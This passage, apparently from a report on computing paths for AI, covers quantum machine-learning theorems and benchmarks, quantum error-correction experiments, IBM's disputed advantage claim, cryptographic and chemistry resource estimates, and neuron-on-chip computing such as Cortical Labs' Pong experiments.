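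The quantum computer then does the linear algebra and, as with HHL, ends with the solution in the amplitudes of a few qubits. To read it out, the user prepares that state many times, measures each copy in a randomly chosen way and stores the results, which physicists call a classical shadow. This record is far too small to reconstruct the full state, but an ordinary computer can later use it to estimate many of the state's properties. Zhao and colleagues added an interference step that preserves plus and minus signs, because the sign determines the predicted class in classification.

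### The classification theorem

Their main machine-learning example is sorting items into two groups, for instance deciding from its words whether a film review is positive. There are N labeled examples, each with D features, such as one for every word in the vocabulary. The learner is a linear classifier. It gives each feature a weight, multiplies each feature's value by its weight, and predicts the label from the sign of the total. If the matrix X has one row per example, y is the list of labels (+1 or −1), and λ sets a penalty on large weights, the weights are

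w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where I is the identity matrix. The predicted label for a new example x′ is the sign of x′ · w.

According to the theorem, a quantum computer can do this with about N samples and a number of qubits that grows only as a power of log D. A conventional machine with memory of size D^0.99, or D to any other power below 1, cannot do it from the same number of samples. For a billion features, log₂ D is about 30, while D^0.99 is about 800 million. On the hardest datasets, a conventional machine with less memory than the theorem requires does hardly better than random guessing.

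The quantum computer's advantage is in memory, because it does the same task equally well with less storage. This advantage would remain even if the conventional machine had unlimited computing time. The advantage of Shor's factoring algorithm, by contrast, would disappear if someone found a fast conventional method.

The proof spreads each useful piece of information over a block of N noisy samples, so that a conventional machine has to carry notes from one block to the next. With S bits of memory, it can carry at most about S × M/N bits over M samples. If the answer depends on K bits, then M × S must be at least about N × K. Giving the conventional machine only as many samples as the quantum computer uses, N × Q², leads to

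S ≥ K / Q².

For a problem called Forrelation, which is about correlations between functions, Q stays constant while K is almost as large as N, so the conventional machine needs almost N bits. Zhao and colleagues finished the proof by constructing classification datasets with this problem embedded in them.

When a dataset keeps changing but the correct classifications stay the same, a conventional machine with too little memory can eventually succeed, but the number of samples it needs grows faster than any fixed power of N.

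The quantum guarantee has conditions that resemble those of HHL. The data must be sparse, the condition number κ must be small, and the new example must not lie too close to the boundary between the groups. The bound on the number of samples grows as

N × s⁷ × κ⁴ / γ⁴,

where s is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row or column of X, and γ is the new example's distance from the boundary. If one word appears in 100 reviews, s is at least 100 and s⁷ is at least 10^14. This is a worst-case bound, and the authors consider such bounds loose for real data, but they concede that applying it directly would give "impractical sample counts".

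### Film reviews and blood cells

Zhao and colleagues estimated the savings on real data using film reviews from the Internet Movie Database and single-cell RNA sequencing measurements of gene activity in about 68,000 blood cells. One task was to classify the reviews as positive or negative and the cells by type. The other was principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a dataset varies most.

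The researchers did not run the quantum circuits, because circuits of about 60 qubits are too large for an ordinary computer to simulate. They instead calculated the exact solution conventionally and used its accuracy as the quantum method's score, because the theory guarantees that the quantum method reaches that solution if it gets enough samples.

They measured machine size as the largest number of memory units in use at any moment, counting logical qubits for the quantum computer and stored decimal numbers for the conventional one. The quantum classifier needs

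2 × log₂(N + 2D) + log₂(s + 1) + 4

qubits, with each logarithm rounded up. For 50,000 reviews and a vocabulary of 100,000 words, the commonest of which appears in 30,000 reviews, that comes to 36 + 15 + 4 = 55. Twice as many reviews and words would add only three qubits.

The quantum method used fewer than 60 logical qubits on both datasets. Conventional methods that store every nonzero entry needed about a million times as many memory units, and so did quantum algorithms that rely on QRAM. Conventional streaming methods came closer. They also discard each sample after use, but they keep at least one number per feature. To save memory, they merge features at random, so that several words share a weight. They needed about 10,000 times as many units as the quantum method to match its accuracy. Two methods that are more sophisticated, because they track the most informative features, raised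 accuracy by up to seven percentage points at intermediate sizes but did not change the overall result.

The conventional totals are still small in absolute terms. A million times 60 is 60 million numbers, which take up 240 megabytes at four bytes each, and any recent phone has several gigabytes of memory. The count also equates one logical qubit with one stored number, although a logical qubit consists of many physical qubits and requires elaborate control equipment.

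The comparison also gave every method as many samples and as much time as it needed. The conventional streaming methods came within 2% of their final accuracy after tens of passes through the data. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a simple version of the quantum readout could require on the order of 10^8 passes if an example lay 0.0001 from the boundary. They add that correct labels may not require such precision, and that only simulating the complete circuits would show the true number.

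### From linear classifiers to AI models

The theorems cover linear classifiers, principal components and the estimation of single properties of linear systems, such as the heat that part of an electrical network gives off. A linear classifier has one layer of weights and works with features that someone has already defined, while a language model has many layers and learns its own features. Zhao and colleagues cite the memory demands of large language models as one motivation, but they don't prove anything about training or running one.

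The shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits AI, but a 60-qubit quantum computer can't relieve it. That memory holds a network's billions of weights, and measuring 60 qubits yields at most 60 bits.

The memory advantage also matters only when a conventional machine can't store one number per feature. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion weights, so conventional hardware can already hold a linear classifier with 685 billion features. Babbush and colleagues assumed that a quantum computer takes 170 microseconds to perform one basic logic operation. If it spent only one such operation on each sample, it would take 3.7 years to process 685 billion samples once.

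Even for small datasets, the running time is a problem. Suppose N is a million, the algorithm makes 100 queries (Q) and the allowed error (ε) is 1%. The formula N × Q²/ε gives 10^12 samples, which would take 5.4 years at 170 microseconds each. A conventional machine that can store a million values would have collected nearly all of them after about 14 million random samples. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that, with enough memory, the running time of conventional algorithms grows at a comparable rate, and that these algorithms may be faster in practice because their basic operations are faster.

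They offer two replies. The first is that the small rotations can be done in any order, so a quantum computer might do many at once and finish much sooner. This would presumably take extra qubits, which would reduce the savings. They leave the design of such a machine to future work.

The second reply is that a conventional machine's speed matters less when data arrive live. If the quantum computer keeps pace with the stream, the data source sets the running time, and a faster conventional machine would have to wait for the same samples. Particle colliders and sky surveys are natural candidates for this approach because they produce more data than scientists can easily store. The qubits would have to hold their state while the computation waits for data, which *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (2026) treats as one of the main practical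 requirements. AI developers have less to gain, because they already store their training data and can read them as often as they like.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest a more speculative use, in which a module of fewer than 300 logical qubits could sit beside a language model and record everything that passed through the model. The module could answer only limited questions about this record and could not play back old conversations. They warn that the time needed to load data may remain a barrier to practical use unless someone invents much faster quantum data loading.

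How much the memory advantage matters also depends on whether real datasets resemble the ones constructed for the proof. Zhao and colleagues argue that any conventional algorithm that works on all datasets must also work on the hard ones, so the limit applies to it. That is correct, but a company's algorithm only has to work on that company's data. Zhao and colleagues compared their method with general-purpose algorithms and left comparisons with methods tailored to particular datasets for later work.

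### A benchmark on cancer data

A study of cancer data gives some idea of how much tailored methods can shrink a dataset. In *Benchmarking Quantum and Classical Machine Learning Models on Oncological Data*, Leither, Lubinski and colleagues (2026) used a standard classical technique to select the genes that best distinguish subtypes of breast cancer. It reduced 18,206 genes to about 44, and models trained on the smaller set classified new patients more accurately, which shows how few features a biological dataset may need. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, because choosing the genes still required a score for each one.

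In this study, Leither and colleagues were mainly looking for a different kind of quantum advantage. They work at Cascade Quantum, which is developing quantum machine learning software, and they trained quantum circuits with adjustable angles. To avoid barren plateaus, they trained a four-qubit circuit first, then started larger ones, up to ten qubits, from its settings. They tested the circuits on seven datasets that earlier quantum studies had used or that came from the same collections: one of tumor-cell measurements, three of gene activity and three of medical images. For comparison, they used a program to search for the best conventional neural network for each dataset.

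Leither and colleagues found no strong evidence of a quantum advantage on any of the seven datasets. Every quantum model learned its training data perfectly, but the quantum and classical models had similar accuracy on new data. For most circuit sizes, the difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers also estimated how many qubits each dataset would need so that examples with different labels no longer looked identical. The tumor-cell and gene datasets needed about 15 to 21, well below the 50 or so at which conventional computers can no longer simulate the circuit. The image datasets needed between 27 and 66, depending on how they prepared the images.

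The benchmark weakens earlier hopes, raised in the quantum machine-learning literature itself, that these particular datasets would show a quantum advantage. It doesn't test quantum oracle sketching, which is a different method. Its circuits had ten simulated qubits, so the results can't show what 50 real ones would do. The gene datasets were also small, with at most 671 samples.

### Learning from quantum states

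The evidence for an advantage is much stronger when the data are themselves quantum states, for example from a quantum sensor or a physics experiment. A conventional computer can't store such a state, so someone has to measure it first, which destroys most of the information. A quantum computer can process the state before measuring it. For principal component analysis, conventional sampling methods removed the exponential quantum advantage on ordinary data, but according to Tomašev and colleagues, a provable exponential advantage remains on quantum data.

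Danaci, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits*, asked whether such an advantage would persist despite the noise in present-day hardware. They simulated up to 22 qubits and extrapolated the results to larger sizes. They chose a contrived task because theorists had already proved a quantum advantage for it. Each example is a state of n qubits whose 2^n amplitudes all have the same size but differ in sign. The learner has to report whether two paired amplitudes have the same or opposite signs. A hidden pattern determines the pairs, and the learner can work it out from labeled examples.

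Once a quantum learner has the pattern, it can run a short circuit that makes the paired amplitudes interfere. Without noise, it then needs only one copy of a new state to answer correctly. A conventional learner has to choose its measurements before it has the pattern, and the number of copies it needs grows exponentially with n.

For one common type of noise, the best conventional strategy in the study required roughly 2^(1.5n) copies for n qubits. At 30 qubits that is about 35 trillion copies, which would take just over a year to collect at one per microsecond. With other types of noise, the conventional learner would need that long at about 40 qubits. On the poorest of the three simulated devices, the advantage was often only hours and appeared only in favorable settings. Danaci and colleagues mention 60% as a realistic accuracy for the quantum learner, compared with 50% for guessing.

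Researchers have already demonstrated related advantages on real hardware, including an experiment cited by Danaci and colleagues in which up to 55 trapped-ion qubits beat the conventional limit in a specially designed game. The source of useful quantum data is less clear. Tomašev and colleagues note that most of today's quantum sensors rely on single particles or collections of independent ones, while the largest learning advantages require states of many particles. Moving such a state from a sensor into a quantum computer is also difficult. The text, images and computer code that train today's AI models are not quantum states, so this advantage doesn't apply to them.

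### Training data made by quantum computers

Quantum computers could also help AI indirectly, by producing training data for conventional models. Tomašev and colleagues suspect that this will be quantum computing's first contribution to AI with real-world impact, starting with chemistry and materials.

Chemists want to predict how electrons behave in a molecule, because this determines how the molecule bonds and reacts. The computation needed by accurate conventional methods grows at least as the sixth power of the molecule's size, so doubling the size takes at least 64 times as much computation. The usual alternative, density functional theory, takes only 8 to 16 times as much when the size doubles, but it depends on an approximation that fails for some materials. AI models already help by learning from calculations on small molecules and then making predictions for new arrangements of atoms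 with a fraction of the computation, but their predictions can be only as reliable as the calculations they learned from.

A quantum computer could supply better training examples where conventional calculations are inaccurate and experiments are difficult. It would simulate a molecule, measure the result in random ways and store the measurements as a classical shadow. A conventional model would then train on many of these shadows and make predictions for molecules the quantum computer had never simulated.

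This approach avoids most of the difficulties with quantum machine learning. As with other uses in chemistry, there is little data to load and only a few properties to read out. Slow quantum operations also matter less, because the quantum computer does each calculation once and the trained model can reuse what it learned millions of times. The model runs on ordinary chips, so a few quantum computers could serve a whole industry.

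Theoretical results suggest that a limited amount of such data can be very useful. Tomašev and colleagues cite proofs that the right training data makes some problems in quantum physics easy for a simple conventional model, even though these problems are believed to be exponentially hard for a conventional computer working from scratch. Training data doesn't make every problem easy. Factoring, for example, probably remains hard.

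Speed would still limit how many examples a quantum computer could produce. If one simulation took a day, it would produce 365 a year. That could be enough to correct a model in the few places where it is most wrong, but not to train a large one from scratch. Conventional methods are also improving, including neural networks that represent quantum states directly.

The immediate result would be better AI for chemistry, which is far from better general-purpose AI. Tomašev and colleagues expect data generated by quantum computers to be used eventually in other applications, and suggest that AI agents might call on quantum computers as tools. They don't say how either would improve a model's general abilities. The clearest connection to AI timelines is still the search for better chip materials, which industry would then have to learn to manufacture.

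## How close quantum computers are to useful size

Accurately simulating a useful molecule takes a quantum computer billions of operations in a row. Physical qubits, such as trapped ions or small superconducting circuits, go wrong about once in a thousand two-qubit operations even on good machines. Engineers hope to use error correction to make errors rare enough for calculations of this length.

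### Correcting errors without looking at the data

Stray fields and imperfect control pulses disturb a qubit, and so does leaving it idle. A disturbance can swap the qubit's 0 and 1, or it can flip the sign of one amplitude, which disrupts the interference that quantum algorithms depend on.

An ordinary computer can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. If each copy fails 1% of the time, the vote fails about 0.03% of the time, because at least two copies have to fail. A quantum computer can't do this directly, since no operation can copy an unknown quantum state and measuring a qubit ends its superposition. Instead, an error-correcting code spreads the state of one logical qubit over many physical qubits. Extra qubits repeatedly check whether small groups of these are consistent, which helps locate errors without revealing the stored value. An ordinary program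 called a decoder then works out the most likely errors from the pattern of failed checks.

The code distance, d, is the smallest number of physical errors that can change the logical state without failing any check. A code of distance d can detect up to d − 1 errors and correct up to (d − 1)/2. At distance 2, a failed check shows that something went wrong but not where, so the user has to throw the run away, and correcting an error requires a distance of at least 3.

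Companies count both error-detected and error-corrected qubits as logical qubits. *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (Ivezic, 2026) describes a machine that held 30 logical qubits in 80 atoms with a distance-2 code. Error detection works well only for short calculations, because runs with a detected error are discarded. If each step has a 1% chance of a detected error, 37% of 100-step runs survive, but only one 1,000-step run in 23,000 does.

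Correction has a cost too, because the extra qubits and checks can themselves fail. Above a certain physical error rate, the threshold, a larger code adds errors faster than it removes them. Below the threshold, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, give the logical error rate as proportional to

(p / p_th)^((d+1)/2),

where p is the physical error rate and p_th is the threshold. Each step up in distance, from 3 to 5 or from 5 to 7, divides the logical error rate by p_th/p, which physicists write as Λ. Better hardware therefore helps twice over, because it lowers the starting error rate and makes every added layer of protection more effective.

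The number of qubits alone is a poor guide to what a quantum computer can do. If each operation fails with probability ε, a calculation with G operations has a chance of about e^(−Gε) of finishing without an error. At one failure in a thousand, that chance falls to 37% after a thousand operations, however many qubits the machine has. Machines without error correction can run longer calculations only when a partly wrong answer is still of some use. In *Large-Scale Quantum Circuit Simulation on an Exascale System for QPU Benchmarking* (2026), Quantinuum's 98-qubit trapped-ion computer, Helios, ran an optimization circuit with 93 qubits and 12,834 two-qubit gates and still did better than random guessing. A supercomputer could check the results only for circuits of up to 48 qubits.

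### From Google's memory to Helios

In 2024 Google showed clearly that a larger error-correcting code could make a stored qubit last longer. Its researchers kept one logical qubit in a grid of superconducting qubits and measured the error rate at code distances 3, 5 and 7. Each increase in distance roughly halved the error rate (Λ was 2.14). The largest code, with 101 physical qubits, failed in 0.143% of rounds of checks, or about one in 700, which is far too often for a useful algorithm. The experiment tested only memory and did not use the logical qubit in a calculation.

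Lavasani and colleagues at Quantinuum ran a similar test on Helios in 2026 with much better results. They prepared a logical qubit in a known state, ran 20 rounds of checks, then measured the qubit and compared the result with the initial state.

| Code distance | Physical qubits used | Runs | Failed runs | Errors per million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 550 |
| 5 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 38 |
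| 7 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 |

On average, each step cut the error rate about twelvefold. Much of the gain came from correcting leakage, in which an ion leaves the two energy levels that represent 0 and 1 and then disrupts operations on its neighbors. Laser pulses returned leaked ions to those levels, which cut the logical error rate fourfold at code distance 3 and eightfold at code distance 5. The pulses added no time because they ran while other ions were moving or cooling.

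The high Λ matters more than the headline error rate. If Λ stayed the same at larger code distances, a distance-13 code of the same design, with 253 physical qubits, would fail about three times in a billion rounds. Google's 2024 hardware would have needed a distance above 40 and more than 3,000 physical qubits to reach that rate. This extrapolation assumes that no rarer type of error appears once the common ones are gone.

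The figure of five errors per million is based on three failed runs, with a 68% confidence interval of about three to nine. It also measures only how well a qubit is stored. Quantinuum's chief executive, Rajeeb Hazra, described "up to a million operations with five errors" (Stevens, 2026, *Quantum error correction ushers quantum into the data center*), but those operations were rounds of checking an idle qubit. For logical two-qubit operations, the paper reports 70 errors per million at distance 5. The same test at distance 7 needs two large blocks of qubits at once, which would take more ions than Helios has.

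Those operations were all Clifford gates. Clifford gates can create a great deal of entanglement, the quantum correlation between qubits, but an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of them. To do anything hard, a quantum computer needs at least one other kind of gate, usually the T gate. In most codes the T gate takes much more work, because the machine has to prepare a special state, check it and then use it up. The machine also has to decode errors while the calculation is running, since the next step depends on the result. Lavasani and colleagues decoded errors afterward, although they showed that some decoders, including two neural networks, were fast enough to keep up.

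Quantinuum has since reported the missing combination. *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* (Ur Rehman, 2026) reports that the company's Helios computer ran a universal logical computation, one whose set of gates can express any quantum algorithm, while Nvidia graphics chips decoded its errors live.

Ivezic (2026), in *Quantinuum Color Code on Helios*, argues that speed is now Helios's main constraint. The neural decoders took a few tenths of a millisecond per round of error correction, about a tenth of the time Helios takes to run the round, so each round lasts several milliseconds. Google's superconducting qubits complete a round in about a microsecond. At four milliseconds each, 100 million rounds in sequence would take more than four and a half days. Babbush and colleagues based their discouraging break-even times on much faster operations, so a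 quadratic speedup is even less practical with slow ions.

### Running whole algorithms

A quantum computer with good memory and good gates may still fail to run a complete algorithm correctly. In *Fault-tolerant execution of error-corrected quantum algorithms* (2026), Perlin, He and colleagues from JPMorganChase and Quantinuum tested complete algorithms on Helios and its predecessor, H2. They used a distance-3 code with seven physical qubits per logical qubit, and built each algorithm only from fault-tolerant components, which keep any single fault from causing an error the code can't correct.

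One of the algorithms was HHL, the quantum method for linear equations, which the team used on a physics equation with four unknowns. To save T gates, they replaced one rotation with an approximation that had about 97% fidelity. Adding rounds of error correction during the run made the result more accurate, even though it lengthened the circuit. A person can solve four equations by hand, so the experiment tested how well the computer could run HHL, not whether HHL is useful.

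The other algorithm, QAOA, looks for good solutions to optimization problems, such as which assets to put in a portfolio. Encoded circuits with up to eight logical qubits and nine T gates did about as well as the same circuits without encoding. The largest run used 12 logical qubits, 97 physical qubits and 2,132 physical two-qubit gates, and its answers were better than random.

An encoded circuit breaks even when it performs as well as the unencoded one, but a useful machine has to do far better. The T gate was the weakest part, with an error of about 0.27%, which is worse than that of a bare two-qubit gate on the same family of machines. Perlin and colleagues also point out that combining fault-tolerant parts doesn't guarantee a fault-tolerant computation. A full computation also needs error correction between its steps, which their circuits didn't always have.

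*Below-threshold execution of fault-tolerant ripple-carry addition* (Nelson, Landahl and Baczewski, 2026) reports a clearer gain on a smaller task, adding one-bit numbers on Helios. Error-detecting codes and an extra check on the arithmetic cut the rate of wrong sums from 0.35% without encoding to about 0.006%. The lower figure is based on a single failure, after the team filtered out bursts of errors, and its uncertainty is nearly as large as the figure itself.

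### IBM's claim of quantum advantage

On July 30, 2026, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced a computation that they said no conventional computer could practically reproduce. It used 70 logical qubits, 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates, and took about 15 minutes. Jay Gambetta, who heads IBM's research division, declared that the "quantum advantage era" had arrived. The same day, IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* presented two more claims by partner companies.

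The task was to draw random samples from the output of a complicated circuit. Such tasks have no practical use. Physicists like them because they are hard for conventional computers, but the same difficulty makes the answers hard to check. The new experiment offered a way around this, which Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, set out in three steps:

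1. They ran a circuit made only of Clifford gates. Its correct output is easy to calculate, so they could measure the fidelity, which is 1 when the machine produces exactly the intended state.
2. They added T gates, which make the circuit hard to simulate, but only in places where the error checks would give the same results as before.
3. They calculated how much harm the T gates could have done to the fidelity and subtracted it, which gave a guaranteed minimum for the hard circuit.

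The July experiment had a guaranteed fidelity of 0.284. Its code only detected errors, though IBM called it error correction, and the researchers discarded every run that failed a check. This let them fit 70 logical qubits into 97 physical ones. In a later version they kept only about one run in 2,600. Martiel and colleagues acknowledge that having to discard runs keeps this approach from scaling up indefinitely.

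Within weeks, Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026) published the first response, *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*. They noticed that the qubits formed a chain with two loose ends, so a conventional computer could start at one end and work along the chain instead of following all 70 qubits forward in time. The largest table it had to store had 2^35 entries instead of 2^70 and fitted on eight graphics chips. With 256 chips, they calculated the probabilities of all 2,051 published outputs in 37 minutes. They estimated that the same chips could produce samples as good as IBM's in under 11 minutes. Their results also suggested a fidelity of about 0.35, consistent with IBM's minimum. The quantum computer had therefore performed as IBM said, but it had not done anything beyond the reach of conventional machines.

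Martiel and colleagues, with their critics now as co-authors, then joined the ends of the chain into a ring and ran a new circuit with 64 qubits and 314 T gates. In November, Qiu, Qing and colleagues simulated that circuit too (*Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, 2026). Eight graphics chips took 864 seconds to produce as many samples as the quantum computer had produced in 870 seconds, with a guaranteed fidelity of 0.908 compared with the quantum computer's 0.349.

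Qiu and colleagues trace the weakness to the error checks, which cover the early part of the circuit so thoroughly that they leave almost no room there for T gates. Of the 314 T gates, 278 were in the last ten of 73 layers, where they add little to the computation needed for a simulation. Within a week the quantum team posted a third circuit, with 35 T gates in its first half and a lower guaranteed fidelity of 0.162. The methods that Qiu and colleagues used cannot simulate this circuit.

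Similarly, Google researchers estimated in 2019 that a conventional computer would take 10,000 years to do what their 53-qubit chip did in 200 seconds, but better algorithms later brought the conventional time below the chip's. Quantum computers may well outperform conventional ones at such sampling tasks soon, because the memory needed for a simulation can grow very quickly. For IBM's circuits without internal T gates, Qiu and colleagues put the memory requirement at 256 gibibytes for 70 qubits and a thousand times as much for 90. But success at sampling would not show that a quantum computer can run a long algorithm correctly.

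### What codebreaking and chemistry require

Codebreaking has the longest record of estimates of how large a useful quantum computer would have to be. RSA, a widely used encryption method, is secure only as long as nobody can factor very large numbers, and a large enough quantum computer could do so using Shor's algorithm. In 2012 researchers estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take about a billion physical qubits. Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå lowered the estimate in 2019 to 20 million qubits running for eight hours. In 2025 Gidney, who works at Google, lowered it to under a million qubits running for less than a week. In February 2026 the startup Iceberg Quantum published a design that would need fewer than 100,000.

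The estimate has therefore fallen by a factor of 10,000 in 14 years, or by nearly half each year on average, without any change in the assumed physical error rate of one in a thousand. The savings came from better algorithms and denser codes. Some of them reduce the number of qubits but make the calculation longer, which is a bigger problem on slow hardware. Gidney assumed rounds of one microsecond. A calculation that takes a week at that speed would take decades at several milliseconds a round, unless the slower machine did much more in parallel.

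Elliptic-curve encryption, which protects most cryptocurrencies, is an easier target. Google researchers estimated in March 2026 that fewer than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates would break a 256-bit key. (A Toffoli gate acts on three qubits and costs several T gates.)

The usual benchmark in chemistry is FeMoco, a cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulfur atoms that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Chemists would like to understand it because making fertilizer industrially uses a great deal of energy. In 2021 researchers estimated that calculating its lowest energy would take about four million physical qubits and nearly four days. *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (2026) gives an estimate of 6,808 qubits and 23.6 hours.

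That is an almost 600-fold drop in five years, but the two estimates aren't directly comparable. The newer one is for a smaller model of the molecule, with 54 orbitals. It also assumes cat qubits, and nobody has built a computer with thousands of them. Cat qubits are superconducting devices that very rarely swap 0 and 1, so the error-correcting code mainly has to correct sign errors.

### Company plans and expert forecasts

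IBM aims to deliver a machine in 2029 that can run 100 million gates on 200 logical qubits, and one in 2033 that can run a billion gates on 2,000 logical qubits. Quantinuum also promises fault-tolerant computing by 2029, in a press release that Thailand Business News published as *Quantinuum Breaks Error-Correction World Record by 10x*.

A machine needs an error rate of one in 100 million per gate to have even a 37% chance of running 100 million gates without an error. The best logical two-qubit operations on Helios have an error rate 7,000 times higher. If each increase of two in code distance kept cutting that rate ninefold, as going from 3 to 5 did, distance 13 would be enough. Each logical qubit would then need 253 physical qubits, so 200 logical qubits would take about 50,000 ions, and Helios has 98. Denser codes, including the kind IBM plans to use, would need considerably fewer. The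 physics now looks favorable, and most of the remaining work is building much larger machines without making their qubits worse.

Companies have a mixed record of meeting earlier roadmaps. IBM said in 2020 that it would build chips with 127, 433 and 1,121 qubits in 2021, 2022 and 2023, and it did. But the largest chip was little used because its qubits made too many errors, and IBM turned to smaller, more accurate chips. It also dropped a later goal of more than 4,000 qubits by 2025. Rigetti, a smaller company, announced in 2018 that it would have a 128-qubit machine within a year, but four years later it was offering 80 qubits. Companies have met targets for physical qubits more reliably than they have used those qubits for useful calculations. The 2029 targets are the first major ones to specify reliable operations.

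Experts now expect powerful quantum computers sooner than they used to. The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research organization, regularly asks specialists how likely it is that a quantum computer able to break RSA-2048 in a day will exist within ten years. Their average answer was 19–34% in 2024 and 28–49% in 2025. These are ranges because the experts answered in probability bands, which analysts can interpret in different ways. In November 2025 Aaronson called it a live possibility that a fault-tolerant machine would run Shor's algorithm before the US presidential election of 2028. He later explained that he meant factoring any number at all, even 15, which is much easier than breaking encryption.

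### A hundred million gates and 10^26 FLOP

The largest AI training runs use more than 10^26 FLOP. IBM's planned machine would run 10^8 gates, which is 18 orders of magnitude fewer. But a gate and a FLOP are different operations, and the difference favors the quantum computer in some ways and the AI training run in others.

A gate usually does much less computation than a FLOP. According to figures from Hoefler and colleagues, multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes about 340 of the simplest logical operations. All 100 million gates would therefore be enough for about 300,000 multiplications, far fewer than the 100 million needed to multiply a list of 10,000 numbers by a 10,000-by-10,000 matrix.

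But one gate can change all 2^200 (about 10^60) amplitudes of a register of 200 logical qubits, which no practical number of FLOP could match. For a problem with an exponential quantum speedup, 10^8 gates could achieve more than 10^26 FLOP could. Gates can't be converted to FLOP at a fixed rate, because the value of a gate depends on the algorithm.

The comparison is still informative for ordinary arithmetic on ordinary data, which is how companies train AI now. The quantum computer gets no exponential speedup on such work, and the gap of 18 orders of magnitude understates its disadvantage. The gate count also limits how much data the machine can use. Even if every gate took in one new bit, 100 million gates could take in only 12.5 megabytes, less than a fifty-thousandth of the size of DeepSeek-V3's weights. A 256-bit encryption key and the description of a molecule such as FeMoco both fit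 easily within that limit.

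## Living neurons and DNA as computing hardware

Quantum computers are poorly suited to learning from text and images, but animals learn from sights and sounds using very little energy. Biological computing is the attempt to store and process information with living cells or biological molecules such as DNA. In its best-known form, researchers grow neurons on an electronic chip and give them tasks. Neuromorphic engineering, by contrast, makes silicon chips that imitate some features of neurons but contain no living cells.

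### The 20-watt argument

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and *First Organoid Intelligence (OI) workshop to form an OI community* calls its efficiency and capacity for learning unmatched by any computer. *Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of about 10^18 FLOP per second. An Nvidia H100 chip does about 10^15 and draws around 1,300 watts, including its share of the server. Matching that estimate would take about a thousand H100s drawing 1.3 megawatts, so the brain would be about 65,000 times as energy-efficient. Other estimates of the brain's computing are orders of magnitude lower and would shrink this advantage in proportion.

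Cortical Labs, an Australian company that sells neuron chips, has offered them to its government as an alternative to "energy-intensive AI expansion", according to Information Age's *This Melbourne data centre runs on human brain cells*. Its researchers Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a general biological intelligence could in theory arrive before artificial general intelligence, because biological systems are so efficient (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*).

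The case for neurons as energy-efficient hardware assumes that the brain's efficiency carries over to cells in a dish. But a culture is a few hundred thousand neurons that connected themselves without a brain's evolved specialized regions, blood supply, or years of experience. The brain's efficiency also depends on the task, and neurons on a chip always work on tasks that people set for them. A person who takes five minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper uses about 6,000 joules of brain energy, while a conventional chip does the arithmetic with less than a billionth of a joule.

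### How a neuron chip works

Technicians start with stem cells, often made by reprogramming an adult's cells, and use chemical signals to turn them into neurons. Zhou's team at Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute placed up to 200,000 neurons on each chip and let them mature for 60 days before testing them. The cells need a temperature of 37°C and regular changes of nutrient fluid. They usually form a flat layer, but some groups use organoids, small balls of tissue that can contain several million neurons.

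The chip has an array of electrodes that can deliver small electrical pulses and detect voltage spikes from nearby neurons. Cortical Labs' commercial system, the CL1, has 64 electrodes, 60 of them usable. Software turns the task into pulses, for example by sending them more often when a signal is stronger. It then turns the neurons' spikes into an action, for example based on which region of the chip became most active.

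Training is the hard part because researchers can't directly change the connections in a culture, as a program can change the weights of a digital network. They have to get the neurons to change them. Cortical Labs delivers predictable pulses after a success and random ones after a failure. This method relies on the free energy principle, a theory that networks of neurons reorganize themselves to make their input more predictable. If the theory is right, the neurons should come to avoid activity that leads to random pulses.

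### Pong and the word "sentience"

Kagan and colleagues tested this with a simplified version of the video game Pong. They used human and mouse neurons, about 800,000 according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Clump of Human Brain Cells on a Computer Chip*. Eight electrodes signaled the ball's position to the neurons. Activity in some regions of the chip moved the paddle up, and activity in others moved it down. The neurons received a tenth of a second of regular pulses after a hit and four seconds of unpredictable pulses after a miss.

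The researchers compared the cultures with chips that held only nutrient fluid, with cultures that got no information about the ball, and with a simulated paddle that moved at random. Over 399 sessions, only the cultures that could sense the ball hit it more often in the last 15 minutes of a session than in the first five. The human neurons began worse than the controls, so part of their gain was recovery from a bad start, but they finished ahead of every control group. In another 486 sessions, cultures improved significantly only with the full feedback, and not when silence replaced the pulses or when the ball simply bounced on after a miss. The standard of play was low, and the researchers counted anything over three hits in a row as a long rally.

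The paper called this behavior "sentient", which it defined as "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), thirty scientists disputed the central claim that a single layer of neurons had shown intelligent and sentient behavior. Kagan, Razi and colleagues replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023) that they had meant a modest technical term from the free energy literature, and suggested that future papers include glossaries. Most readers take "sentience" to mean the capacity to feel, which the experiment did not test for.

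In *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory*, Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi (2024) of the University of Reading connected a water-filled polymer gel to Pong, and the gel, like the neurons, got better at the game. Electric pulses move ions through the gel quickly, but the ions drift back much more slowly, so the gel keeps a trace of earlier pulses. The neurons may still have been learning, but the result shows that a system can improve at Pong with only a simple physical memory, so the game is weak evidence of anything brain-like.

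### Organoids

*A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes two ways researchers use neuron cultures. In closed-loop training, such as training a culture to play Pong, feedback is supposed to change the neurons. In reservoir computing, the tissue turns each input into a complicated pattern of activity without being deliberately trained, and a conventional program learns to read the pattern.

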